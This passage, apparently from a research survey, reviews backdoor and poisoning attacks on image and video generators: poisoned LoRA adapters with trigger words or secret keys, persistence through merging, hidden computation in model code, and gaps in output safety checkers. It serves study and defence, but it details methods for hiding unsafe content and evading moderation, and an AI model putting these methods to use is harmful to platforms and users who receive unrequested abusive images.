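Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware, leaked passwords and keys, and dangerous files in the pickle format, which can run code when opened, according to its *Hub documentation*. One outside scanner, from the company JFrog, parses any code it finds and looks for malicious uses. These checks protect the user's computer, but a poisoned adapter needs no malicious code because its hidden behaviour is in the same matrices of numbers as its advertised style. Uploaders can also sign their files, but according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page, a signature guarantees a file's origin and not its safety.

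Civitai has tightened its content rules since 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the platform banned several kinds of content, including self-harm, under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* describes a later ban on models made to depict real people. In April 2026, according to the TechTactician blog post *6 Sites Like Civitai*, the platform split into a main site without mature content and a separate site for it. Moderators have to discover a model's hidden function before they can enforce such rules against it.

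### Why simple poisoning fails in an adapter

MasqLoRA first tested an ordinary adapter trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned image-caption pairs. The clean images showed cars, while the poisoned ones showed a cat, a dog or a plane and had captions with a common adjective before "car". The adapter was meant to draw the wrong object only when the adjective appeared, but it did so in just 5.4% of attempts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL.

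The researchers call the cause semantic conflict. "Car" has a similar vector with and without the adjective. This similarity helped SemBD, whose trigger had to cover paraphrases, but here the attacker wants the two phrases to produce very different pictures. A low-rank adapter has little capacity to learn such a sharp distinction, and training on the clean and poisoned pairs pushes the same few weights in conflicting directions.

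MasqLoRA separates the phrases in the text encoder, before they reach the denoising network. It adds a second loss to the usual one:

$$L_{\text{con}} = (1-s_p)^2 + (1+s_n)^2$$

where $s_p$ is the cosine similarity between the trigger's vector and the target's, and $s_n$ is its similarity to the harmless word's vector. The loss reaches zero when the trigger's vector points the same way as "cat" and directly away from "car". Both are possible only if "cat" and "car" have opposite vectors, so in practice training finds a compromise. With this change, success rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL. Ordinary car prompts still produced pictures that matched the text almost as well as those from a clean adapter. When the researchers gave the extra loss too much weight, "car" on its own also began to produce cats.

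Chen and colleagues independently found that simple poisoning fails. An adapter trained in the standard way on poisoned data produced sexual pictures in 1.02% of attempts and no bloody ones. Poisoning was easier in the meme experiment because its fine-tuning set had no clean cat pairs to counteract the poisoned ones.

### MasqLoRA's results for unsafe pictures

The 99.8% figure comes from harmless swaps such as cars and cats. In a separate test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers built adapters that advertised one of six art styles, such as oil painting or pixel art, and hid one of six kinds of unsafe content:

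| Hidden content | Average success rate | Range across the six styles |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 82.7% | 79.1% to 87.5% |
| Violence | 83.0% | 78.2% to 87.0% |
| Horror | 80.2% | 75.1% to 85.4% |
| Gore | 79.1% | 75.9% to 82.7% |
| Deformity | 81.2% | 78.1% to 88.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.8% | 79.4% to 84.1% |

The averages weight the six styles equally. They are well below 99.8%, which fits the earlier suspicion that it is easier to make a model swap objects than produce unsafe content.

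The trigger in this test was a term of praise for a picture's quality, of the kind that many people add to prompts out of habit, so unsuspecting users could activate the backdoor often. However, the test prompts contained only the word "picture", the quality term and the name of the style, with no subject. The results therefore do not show how often a request for a cat in the same style would return a violent picture. Such a common trigger is also risky for the attacker, because the first people to try the adapter might see the unsafe pictures and report them.

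The researchers also loaded several poisoned adapters at once. With four object adapters, the success rate was still 91.6%. With four style adapters, it fell from 81.4% to 65.5%, and pictures from ordinary prompts matched those prompts much less closely. They report no test on a public platform.

### PoisonLoRA's two attacks

Chen and colleagues call their first attack concept hijacking. The attacker trains a copy of a popular adapter to imitate the original's style but add something to the picture when the prompt contains a particular common word. In their tests, the additions were a brand's logo and the address of an invented phishing site.

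The second attack, task injection, hides a function behind a secret key, a string of characters that nobody would type by chance. The attacker edits the key and value matrices much as EvilEdit does. The edit needs no pictures and took 17 seconds, while training an ordinary adapter took almost five minutes.

| Hidden content | Who would activate it | Success in local tests | Success on live platforms |
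|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing address | Users who type a common word | 86.4% to 97.8% | 77% to 100% |
| Brand logo | Users who type a common word | 91.2% to 96.4% | 83% to 100% |
| Sexual pictures | Anyone with the secret key | 84.8% to 99.2% | Not tested |
| Bloody pictures | Anyone with the secret key | 90.0% to 100% | Not tested |

For each local result, the researchers took 50 everyday captions, added the trigger and made ten pictures from each. Software judged the pictures, and people rechecked those it rejected. Without any adapter, the base model drew the logo in 13.8% of pictures when the prompt contained the chosen word, so that is the logo's baseline.

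The secret key worked less reliably when the prompt also contained the word for the adapter's advertised style. With a line-art adapter, the success rate fell from 84.8% to 47.8% for sexual pictures and from 98.0% to 28.4% for bloody ones. The change was often small with other adapters.

### The tests on Civitai and Liblib

The live tests covered only the logo and the phishing address, because sexual or bloody tests would have broken the platforms' rules. Many of the success rates were 100%, but the phishing attack's rate fell to 77% in one setting on Liblib. The paper's abstract, however, claims success rates of about 100% on both platforms across four scenarios.

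The poisoned adapters passed the checks at upload, and the platforms' own online generators then ran them. Chen and colleagues kept all the adapters private, so nobody else could use them, and deleted them after the tests. This was an easier test than a public release, because private files attract no complaints. The researchers do not claim that the adapters would survive later scans or user complaints.

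Chen and colleagues ran a separate pilot to check whether people would download an adapter from an unknown uploader. They published harmless variants of popular adapters, which gained more than 100 downloads and "creations" (apparently pictures made with them on the platform) within 24 hours. As evidence, they give the platform's statistics for one such adapter as an example. These statistics do not show how many different people were involved, or whether anyone merged the files into new models. The researchers present the pilot as supportive evidence, not as a general claim about growth. It shows that a look-alike adapter can quickly attract users, although none of the files in the pilot were poisoned.

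The poisoned adapter's image quality would probably not have deterred users. In blind comparisons of pictures made on Civitai, people preferred the poisoned adapter to the original 40% to 60% of the time, with ties counted as half. The logo was harder to hide, since its error trigger rate (how often it appeared by accident) reached 24% on Civitai and 27% on Liblib with some settings.

Chen and colleagues reported their findings to both platforms twice. The platforms acknowledged the reports but gave no details of any planned countermeasures. The researchers share their code only on request, with verified researchers and security teams. The paper is due to appear in November 2026 at CCS, a computer security conference, and there seems to be no independent replication yet. The two groups used different methods, but both hid unsafe content in adapters that otherwise worked, so their results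 support each other on that point.

### Why the hidden function survives merging

A user who switches to a related checkpoint changes the base weights $\theta$ by some amount $\delta_\theta$. A user who adjusts the adapter's strength changes $\alpha$ by $\delta_\alpha$. Chen and colleagues show that both have the same effect as altering the adapter's own weight changes $\Delta$ by an amount $\varepsilon$:

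$$\theta + \delta_\theta + (\alpha+\delta_\alpha)\Delta = \theta + \alpha(\Delta+\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\delta_\theta + \delta_\alpha\Delta}{\alpha}$$

Adding a second adapter fits the same formula, with its contribution as $\delta_\theta$. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know what users will do. It is enough to find an adapter that still works after any sufficiently small change:

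$$\min_{\Delta}\ \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert \le \rho}\ L\big(\theta + \alpha(\Delta+\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here $L$ is a loss that is low when the hidden function works and the adapter otherwise behaves normally, and $\rho$ is the largest change the attacker prepares for. Near a minimum, the loss rises by roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\varepsilon^{T}H\varepsilon$, where $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If the curvature is small, the weights can move some distance before the hidden function fails. The same training also makes the advertised style more robust, so the adapter is no less attractive to users.

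The formula also explains why persistence ends when a user lowers the strength too far. Halving the strength makes $\varepsilon$ half as large as the whole adapter, which is not a small change. With the line-art adapter, the rate of sexual pictures fell from 90% at full strength to 48% at a strength of 0.7 and 2% at 0.5. Too much strength could also break the attack. For one adapter with hidden bloody content, the success rate fell from 100% at normal strength to 6% at 1.5 times normal strength.

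To test merging, the researchers combined an oil-painting adapter that had the hidden sexual function with a clean adapter. The key worked in 80.4% of attempts when the two adapters had equal weights, and in 46.4% when the clean adapter had one and a half times the weight of the poisoned one.

Chen and colleagues also tested a longer chain of merges, using only the logo and the phishing address. They merged a poisoned adapter with one clean adapter after another and tested the result on Civitai. The attack succeeded 100% of the time at every stage, up to the fifth. They write "more than 5 times" in the abstract but report results only up to five.

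If each merge in this chain had averaged two files, the poisoned one would have contributed about 3% of the final weights after five rounds. But in the strength tests, the phishing attack never worked at half strength on any of the five adapters tried, so the merges probably added the adapters together at close to full strength. If so, the chain is good evidence that the hidden function still works when other styles are added, but not that it survives dilution.

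The poisoned adapters also worked on other checkpoints. The researchers made them on one popular checkpoint and tested them on seven others. Success rates were 94% to 100% on the three from Civitai and 83% to 100% on the four from Liblib. An adapter fits only a model whose matrices have the same dimensions, and these adapters were all made for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the result does not extend to models with a different design.

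It is unclear how much of the persistence comes from the special training. The researchers did not report the curvature. The standard training they used for comparison did not produce a working backdoor even before any merge, so the comparison does not show what merging would do to a working but less robust backdoor.

### Willing buyers and unsuspecting users

Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could sell the secret key to people who want sexual pictures. The harm would fall on people depicted without consent, on the platform whose generator made the pictures, and on people who unknowingly include the hidden function in their merged models. The attacker's market might be small while people can get sexual adapters openly. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* summarises a survey of 87,042 models, in which those for sexual and other adult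 content received significantly more engagement than the rest. Stricter rules could make a hidden function more valuable.

Unsuspecting users would be at risk mainly if the function triggered by mistake. With the secret-key adapters, the error trigger rate for sexual pictures was between 0% and 6%. These rates mostly come in steps of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 pictures per setting. If so, a measured rate of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

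Merging could make the leak worse. The oil-painting adapter's error trigger rate was 10% when it had more weight than the clean adapter, and 4% in the other two merges. One unrequested sexual picture in every 10 or 25 would be hard to overlook and would probably lead to complaints, although Chen and colleagues think a casual user might not be alarmed.

Neither study tested the most worrying case in the field: an adapter that shows unsafe pictures to users who type a common word.

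### Inspection and recall by platforms

A platform could test an adapter's behaviour before publishing it. The MasqLoRA paper proposes measuring the similarity between related phrases, such as "car" with and without an adjective, in the base model and again with the adapter. A clean adapter should change the similarity only slightly, whereas the poisoned one made it fall sharply. The paper suggests focusing on common words related to the adapter's advertised subject, since an attacker who wants victims would choose such words. It demonstrates the test on an example but gives no false-alarm rate. A secret key made of arbitrary characters would not be among the words tested.

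Chen and colleagues tried a broader search, in which a program repeatedly altered prompts to find ones that made the poisoned adapter behave unlike the base model. It did not find the exact trigger in either of two tests, although in one its best prompt produced fragments of text resembling the phishing address. Each search took more than 24 hours on one graphics processor, which they consider too slow for routine screening, but that depends on how many adapters a platform receives. Liblib received 261 new adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in a month, so about nine processors could keep up with those. Testing all the 868,069 adapters that people reportedly train on Civitai each month would require about 29,000 processors.

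Scanning the weights is faster. The PEFTGuard detector learns to tell clean adapters from poisoned ones by their weights alone. Chen and colleagues trained it on 200 of each and tested it on 100 new ones, half of them clean. In its best configurations, it was right 84% of the time for familiar hidden content and 78% for unfamiliar content. They conclude that an attacker could probably evade it with a new target. However, it caught every poisoned adapter in both tests, and its weakness was false alarms, which affected 32% of the clean adapters in the first test and 44% in the second. If one upload in 1,000 were poisoned, even the lower rate would produce about 320 false alarms for each correct detection.

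Provenance records can help once someone has found a bad file. Arc en Ciel, a smaller sharing site, publishes file hashes and blocks downloads of any file that has not passed its checks. A platform can use hashes to remove a known bad file and block exact copies, but a merge that includes the file has different weights and therefore a different hash. To remove those merges too, a platform would need a record of the files that went into each one. Uploaders may not know the full history of their components or may have reasons to conceal it.

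404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* shows that released models are difficult to recall even when they haven't been merged with others. After Civitai changed its rules in May 2025, it deleted at least 50,000 models made to depict real people. Users reuploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face under generic names that concealed their purpose. Researchers at the University of Zurich had a list of the deleted models and their hashes, which another platform could use to recognise exact copies.

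For merges with no reliable record, a platform that had kept the withdrawn adapter could compare weights. If $\Delta_{\text{bad}}$ is the withdrawn adapter and $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ the upload, both written as long lists of weight changes, it could calculate

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{new}}\cdot\Delta_{\text{bad}}}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{bad}}\rVert^2}$$

When a merge simply adds adapters whose changes point in unrelated directions, this method gives roughly the strength at which the bad adapter was added. For an unrelated upload, it gives a value close to zero. Neither study tested the method, and further fine-tuning or deliberate disguise could defeat it. It also cannot be applied to copies on users' own computers.

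## Replications on transformer, flow-matching and video generators

Researchers developed most of the attacks described so far on Stable Diffusion 1 or 2, which use a U-Net, have a single text encoder and, in most versions, predict noise. Many newer generators differ on all three points. Researchers have repeated a few of the attacks on such models, mainly Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, a model family that Black Forest Labs introduced in 2024.

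### How the new designs affect the attacks

Many newer generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and passes them through a long stack of similar blocks. BadBlocks hides a backdoor in a U-Net's upsampling layers, which these transformers lack, so it would need a new target. The meme attack and BadT2I should also work on transformers, because they train the network on captioned pictures and don't depend on its layout.

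In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, every cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors from the encoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use joint attention, in which the words and the picture patches form one list and every item attends to all the others:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K_{\text{text}};K_{\text{image}}]^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_{\text{text}};V_{\text{image}}]$$

The semicolons mean that the text and picture rows are stacked. The text vectors now change from block to block and depend partly on the half-finished picture. EvilEdit calculates new key and value matrices for one fixed trigger vector, so the edit may no longer match that vector once it has changed. UCE, an erasure method that uses nearly the same calculation, could weaken for the same reason.

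Both model families also combine CLIP with T5, a text encoder from a language model. An attack that alters only one encoder, as Rickrolling does, should be weaker on these models because the other encoder still encodes the user's actual prompt.

Many newer models learn by flow matching, which replaces noise prediction with velocity prediction. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BadAction*, describe this kind of training for a video model. The noisy latent $z_t$ is a mixture of the clean latent $z_0$ and noise $\epsilon$, and the network estimates the velocity $v$, the direction from one to the other:

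$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad v = \epsilon - z_0$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 for a clean latent to 1 for pure noise. Since $\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)v$, any estimate $\hat{v}$ of the velocity also gives an estimate $\hat{\epsilon}$ of the noise, and the two errors are related by

$$\lVert \hat{v} - v\rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert \hat{\epsilon} - \epsilon\rVert^2}{(1-t)^2}$$

The new loss differs from the old one only in how it weights each step, so dirty-label poisoning should still work, although it may need a different number of pairs.

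Newer training sets are often larger. If the Nightshade results hold at that scale, the extra data makes common words harder to poison but does little to protect against a made-up trigger.

Many developers also replace some web captions with program-generated descriptions. This should weaken simple dirty-label attacks, since a captioning program is unlikely to label a hateful cartoon "a photo of a cat". It would also delete any trigger an attacker had put in the original caption. However, developers who keep some of the original captions also keep some of the poisoned ones, and recaptioning doesn't protect against an attacker who supplies altered weights.

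### Erasure tests on FLUX

Braun and colleagues planted backdoors in FLUX.1 [dev] and then erased nudity with ESD or UCE. They used the same 931 sexual prompts as on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and again counted exposed body parts:

| Erasure method | No backdoor | Text encoder attack | Key and value attack | Deep attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 275 | 287 | 377 | 761 |
| UCE | 245 | 252 | 354 | 702 |

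The results were as expected from the design. Changing the text encoder had almost no effect. The key and value attack, based on EvilEdit, raised the counts by 37% and 45%, compared with roughly fourfold and sixfold increases on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The deep attack nearly tripled the counts. Joint attention could explain why the key and value attack was weaker, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

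Braun and colleagues call this a preliminary study. It covers only attackers who can alter the weights, so it provides no evidence about poisoned data on FLUX. They conclude that erasure is less effective on FLUX because the erased models without a backdoor produced more detections than their Stable Diffusion counterparts. However, that comparison does not account for how much nudity each model produced before erasure.

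He and colleagues tested accidental reversal on FLUX.1-Schnell, a faster version. They removed unsafe content with UCE, fine-tuned the model and asked people to judge the pictures from 50 I2P prompts:

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37 | 11 | 2 |
| After UCE | 43 | 3 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned without UCE | 38 | 9 | 3 |
| UCE, then fine-tuning | 40 | 7 | 3 |

No safety checker blacked out pictures in this test, unlike in their Stable Diffusion test, so the counts are easier to interpret. Fine-tuning undid half of the improvement, and the edited model ended up producing only two fewer unsafe pictures than the one that had never been edited. A rise from three to seven unsafe pictures in 50 could still be due to chance. The paper also reports that 12 of the 43 safe pictures changed to another label after fine-tuning. That cannot be right if 40 were safe afterwards,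 because even if the other seven had all become safe, the total would be only 38.

### A backdoor in the model's program

The strongest results on newer image models come from an attack that needs no poisoned pictures. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026), the attacker adds a hidden computation to the program that runs the model. The computation does nothing until the prompt contains a trigger, which was a look-alike character inside a common word. It then shifts the text encoder's representation of the prompt towards nudity or violence.

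The test prompts included 10,481 everyday captions. A separate vision-language model, InstructBLIP, looked at each picture and answered yes or no to whether it contained nudity or violence:

| Model | Nudity without trigger | Nudity with trigger | Violence without trigger | Violence with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.3% | 19.3% | Near 0% | 27.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.6% | 46.9% | 0.0% | 52.4% |
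| FLUX-1 | 0.8% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 91.4% |

This experiment directly measured how often harmless captions produced unsafe pictures, which most earlier backdoor experiments did not do. Without the trigger, the rates are close to the background rates found in audits of ordinary models. The main weakness is that every result in the table depends on a single program's yes-or-no output.

Briglia and colleagues suggest that more expressive text encoders amplify the effect. The pattern is compatible with this, because the researchers altered only CLIP in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but both CLIP and T5 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. Yet the two newer models still differ from each other by about 40 percentage points. Filtered training data may explain some of the low nudity rate for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but it is less likely to explain the low violence rate, because the filter targeted explicit sexual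 material.

The paper also states that the increase on FLUX exceeded 85 percentage points across datasets, but its results include one exception, a set of 44 prompts on which detected nudity rose 61.4 points, from 13.6% to 75.0%.

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the hidden computation intact because the computation has no trainable parameters. People who read the code may also miss it. The researchers gave 14 machine-learning practitioners clean and altered files for two vision-language models, neither of which is an image generator. Nobody raised a security concern at first. After the practitioners were warned that there might be a backdoor, one person found it in one model and nobody found it in the other. The sample is small, but the practitioners had an easier task than a real user, who would not know which files to read.

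The attack succeeds only if the user runs the attacker's program, because loading the downloaded weights into a trusted copy of the original program leaves out the added computation. The results therefore show that newer generators can readily produce nudity and violence from everyday captions when something shifts their text representations, but not how easily the same models would learn to do this from poisoned training data.

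### Autoregressive image models

Some recent generators do not remove noise at all. An autoregressive model predicts a picture piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it. In the next-scale version, the pieces are whole maps of the picture, from coarse to fine:

$$p(r_1,\ldots,r_K \mid y) = \prod_{s=1}^{K} p(r_s \mid r_1,\ldots,r_{s-1},\,y)$$

where $y$ is the prompt, $r_s$ the map at scale $s$ and $K$ the number of scales. Training usually raises the probability of the maps that belong to the real pictures. As with diffusion, an ideal model would reproduce poisoned pictures in proportion to their share among the examples for a prompt.

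In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced how strongly the prompt's words influenced each layer, scale and position to find where a concept enters such a model. In their erasure experiments, 94.7% of the signals they targeted were in the first two of ten scales, before any fine detail existed. A poisoned concept might therefore begin to shape the picture very early, but they did not trace one.

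They also tested trigger-free poisoning by planting logos in 10% or 25% of the training pictures. They then generated pictures from 100 new prompts and counted how many contained the logo:

| Poisoned share | What training could change | Pictures with the logo | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Whole model | 4.2% | 32.14 |
| 10% | Selected locations | 51.5% | 29.45 |
| 25% | Whole model | 10.5% | 35.80 |
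| 25% | Selected locations | 78.5% | 29.50 |

The high rates require an attacker who controls the training and limits it to the locations in the model where the concept enters. The whole-model results are the relevant ones for an attacker who can only plant pictures on the web. In those results, the logo appeared in generated pictures at well under half its share of the training data. The Nightshade experiments, by contrast, produced error rates far above the poisoned share, but they concentrated the poison on one concept and counted any failure to draw it as an error.

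The experiment used logos, not sexual or violent pictures. Jiang and colleagues did measure unsafe content in their erasure tests, which used all 4,703 I2P prompts. On the model Infinity-8B, an adapted version of ESD reduced nudity detections from 211 to 144, and their own fine-tuning method reduced them to 75. These counts describe the models straight after erasure, so they don't show whether later fine-tuning would bring the nudity back.

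### Video and the problem of time

A text-to-video model has to invent everything that the prompt leaves open, including how the scene changes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BadVideo*, used this freedom to hide a backdoor in two open models. LaVie extends the layers of an image generator to cover time, while Open-Sora 1.2 is a transformer that generates by a flow-based method. The attacker in this study carries out the fine-tuning for a customer and poisons a fifth of the clips. Volunteers then judged whether the hidden content appeared in 100 sampled videos:

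| Hidden content | LaVie | Open-Sora 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| An offensive word split between frames | 92.3% | 79.5% |
| A background object that becomes insulting | 91.6% | 83.3% |
| A mood that becomes unsettling | 90.2% | 93.5% |

The attack success rate was 0% for both LaVie and Open-Sora when they were fine-tuned only on clean clips. The Open-Sora results are the most direct evidence that a backdoor planted with poisoned data can work in a flow-based transformer. After the poisoned LaVie model was fine-tuned further on clean clips, the success rate stayed above 80%, as judged by a multimodal model. However, none of the hidden content was sexual or bloody.

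Disturbing content may appear only partway through a clip, so checking the opening frame would miss it, but checking enough later frames could find it. With the split word, no single frame is offensive, so a checker has to consider several frames together. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for content that unfolds over time. It detected 2% of the poisoned clips when given one frame and 52% when given all 16, which used about 12 times as many tokens. Two models built for moderation detected none.

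Searching for unrequested objects did not reliably identify poisoned clips either. In a test on 50 clean and 50 poisoned clips, multimodal models flagged 18% of the poisoned ones and 22% of the clean ones. Videos normally contain many things the prompt did not mention, so an extra object is weak evidence of tampering.

In interactive video, camera movements can also serve as a trigger. In BadAction, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model that generates a scene as the user moves through it. A particular sequence of camera movements made the picture freeze and stop responding to commands, with an average success rate of 91.0%. The movements were ordinary, so a user might perform the sequence by accident. A frozen picture is a nuisance rather than an unsafe image, but the experiment shows that a search for suspicious words would miss some triggers.

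Developers have begun to apply concept erasure to video as well. *VideoEraser* (2025) includes examples with explicit content on the text-to-video model AnimateDiff.

### Coverage by model family

In the table below, "shown" means researchers measured the unsafe or removed content itself. "Partly shown" means they used a harmless or milder substitute, or ran only a small or preliminary test. "Untested" means none of the studies discussed here covers the combination.

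| Attack | Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX | Autoregressive image models | Video models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-free poisoning | Shown | Untested | Partly shown (logos) | Untested |
| Backdoor in a checkpoint's weights | Partly shown | Partly shown (FLUX, after erasure) | Untested | Partly shown |
| Poisoned adapter | Shown | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Hidden computation in the program | Shown | Shown | Untested | Untested |
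| Harmless fine-tuning that reverses erasure | Shown | Partly shown (FLUX, 50 prompts) | Untested | Untested |
| Backdoor that survives erasure | Shown | Partly shown (FLUX, altered weights only) | Untested | Untested |

All these experiments used models with public weights, because the researchers had to alter a model and compare it with an untouched copy. Outsiders usually can't do this with a closed commercial generator, so the success rates do not transfer directly to such services. Outsiders also have little opportunity to supply altered weights or programs to a company that trains and hosts its own model, so planted training data is their most plausible route. For newer image models, the logo experiment is the only direct evidence about that route.

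## Tests of output safety checkers

A company that hosts a generator can run a safety checker on every picture before the user sees it. In principle this is a good defence against poisoning, because the checker uses only the picture and so could flag a naked body even if the prompt was "a photo of a cat". It doesn't need a list of triggers, access to the training data or a clean model for comparison.

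Defences that start from the prompt can miss this kind of poisoning because the prompt is harmless. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes a system that calculates a safety score by comparing the prompt's vector with those of malicious and benign prompts. If the score reaches a threshold, the generator runs as usual. Otherwise, the system locates unsafe regions in the picture and cleans them. A prompt for a cat would normally reach the threshold, so if a poisoned model returned a violent picture, the system would not clean it.

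An output checker helps only if it recognises the content, and checkers differ greatly in what they recognise.

### How the checkers decide

Stable Diffusion's built-in checker compares embeddings, which are vectors that stand for content. CLIP turns the picture $x$ into a vector $e(x)$, and the checker compares it with stored vectors $c_k$ for a list of sensitive concepts. It blocks the picture if

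$$\max_k\big[\cos(e(x),\,c_k) - \tau_k\big] > 0$$

where $\tau_k$ is the threshold for concept $k$. According to Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, the list has 20 concepts, such as "nude" and "sex", and the checker covers only sexual content. Pictures that resemble none of the concepts pass, however offensive they are.

Other checkers are classifiers that developers train on labelled pictures. Developers trained NudeNet, which detects nudity, from scratch on 160,000 of them. Q16 compares a picture's CLIP features with two learned vectors, one for morally positive pictures and one for morally negative ones. It covers violence and hate but not sexual content, so researchers often combine it with NudeNet. Qu and colleagues built the multi-headed classifier for their 2023 audit, *Unsafe Diffusion*. It adds a small classifier to CLIP for each of the audit's five kinds of unsafe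 content.

A vision-language judge is a general model that takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. The operator can change the rules by rewriting the question. LlavaGuard is an open model of this type, specialised for image safety. Such judges can cover many kinds of content, but they are slower and more expensive. In the UnsafeBench tests, OpenAI's GPT-4V took 50 minutes and cost about $20 per 1,000 pictures.

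### The hateful-meme gap

In the 2023 audit, the multi-headed classifier classified about 90% of the pictures correctly and found 78% of the unsafe ones. Stable Diffusion's checker classified 75% correctly and found 52% of the unsafe ones. But Wu and colleagues, citing the same audit, give the multi-headed classifier's accuracy on hateful memes as 44.19%. If that test contained only hateful memes, the classifier missed about 56% of them. They also report that Stable Diffusion's checker treats Pepe the Frog, one of the memes in their poisoning experiment, as safe.

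The two accuracy figures are compatible because hateful pictures were rare in the audit's data, making up only 35 of the 800 that Qu and colleagues labelled. On a test with that mix, a classifier that missed every hateful picture but made no other mistake would still be right 95.6% of the time.

A checker's overall miss rate is an average over kinds of content:

$$M = \sum_k \pi_k\, m_k$$

Here $m_k$ is the miss rate for kind $k$, and $\pi_k$ is that kind's share of the unsafe pictures in the test. $M$ predicts performance only if the kinds of unsafe pictures occur in the same proportions as in the test. If an attacker always plants content of kind $j$, the miss rate is $m_j$ instead, and the attacker can choose the kind that the checker misses most often.

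Even the miss rate for one kind of content may be misleading, because it averages over different pictures. A classifier that misses 56% of hateful memes may block one meme almost every time and rarely block another. A poisoned model keeps producing variations of the same image, so a checker that misses one will probably miss most of the others.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to what developers designed the checkers to find. Most classifiers look for content that the general public considers unsafe, but a hateful meme does harm through a meaning that outsiders may not know. A checker without examples of Pepe as a hate symbol would treat the image as an ordinary cartoon frog.

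### Content and poisoning method

A checker that receives two identical pictures gives the same answer for both, even if one came from dirty-label data and the other from a poisoned adapter. The share of attempts in which the unsafe picture reaches the user is therefore

$$\text{leak rate} = s \times m$$

where $s$ is the attack success rate without a checker and $m$ is the miss rate for the pictures that the attack produces. Suppose that a sophisticated backdoor always produces nudity and the checker misses 10% of it. Users see the nudity in 10% of attempts. A crude attack that succeeds only half the time, but with a symbol that the checker never recognises, reaches users in 50% of attempts.

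The poisoning method can still affect detection indirectly by changing what the picture looks like. A checker trained on clear examples of a meme might miss the mixtures of cat and meme that a weak attack produces, although users might also be less likely to recognise the meme in them.

### Results by category in UnsafeBench

Qu and colleagues collected about 10,000 pictures for their benchmark, roughly half from LAION-5B and half from Lexica, a gallery of generated pictures. Three of the researchers labelled them as safe or unsafe in 11 categories. The three agreed only moderately, so some of the checkers' apparent errors are disputes about the label.

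They scored eight checkers by F1, which combines misses and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of unsafe pictures that the checker caught, $FN$ the number it missed and $FP$ the number of safe pictures it flagged. A perfect checker scores 1. The table gives the score for real pictures first and for generated ones second:

| Checker | Sexual | Violence | Hate |
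|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.83, 0.73 | Not covered | Not covered |
| NudeNet | 0.65, 0.60 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Q16 | Not covered | 0.69, 0.61 | 0.64, 0.34 |
| Multi-headed classifier | 0.69, 0.82 | 0.25, 0.53 | 0.32, 0.23 |
| GPT-4V | 0.87, 0.83 | 0.77, 0.71 | 0.56, 0.25 |

Most of the checkers did worse on generated pictures than on real ones. The multi-headed classifier did better on generated sexual and violent pictures, probably because its developers had trained it on generated pictures. All three checkers in the table that cover hate scored lower on generated pictures in that category.

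The checkers' F1 scores for hate look worse than their error rates. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless ones, while Q16 missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%. These rates and the F1 scores imply that only about 16% of the pictures in the category were hateful, so false alarms could easily outnumber correct detections. With the same error rates, both checkers would have had an F1 of about 0.75 if half the pictures had been hateful. Comparisons of F1 scores between categories, or between real and generated pictures, therefore partly reflect the share of unsafe pictures in each set.

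Among the pictures that both checkers missed, Qu and colleagues found 58 with hateful content. Some showed swastika tattoos or the Happy Merchant meme, which the poisoning experiment also used.

Artistic style also weakened some checkers. The researchers took 17 unsafe photographs that NudeNet, Q16 or a third classifier had identified correctly, and made oil-painting versions and versions split into a grid. Detection generally fell as the style became stronger or the grid finer. This could matter for poisoned adapters, since MasqLoRA hid nudity and gore in adapters advertised as adding styles such as oil painting, but the benchmark did not include pictures from poisoned adapters.

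Training on a broader set of pictures helped. Qu and colleagues built PerspectiveVision by fine-tuning LLaVA, an open vision-language model, on most of their labelled data. It had an average F1 of 0.84 on five outside collections, about the same as GPT-4V's 0.83. On the one collection of generated pictures, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4V. These models date from 2024 or earlier and current checkers may do better, so the benchmark is stronger evidence that performance varies with content than of how well the best checkers now perform.

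### Leaks and false alarms at a million pictures a day

This example applies published error rates to an invented workload. Suppose a service makes a million pictures a day and poisoning turns 1,000 of them into hateful memes. If the safety checker has a miss rate $m$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the service shows $1{,}000\,m$ hateful pictures and blocks $999{,}000\,f$ harmless ones each day.

| Checker | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Hateful pictures shown | Harmless pictures blocked | Hateful share of blocked pictures |
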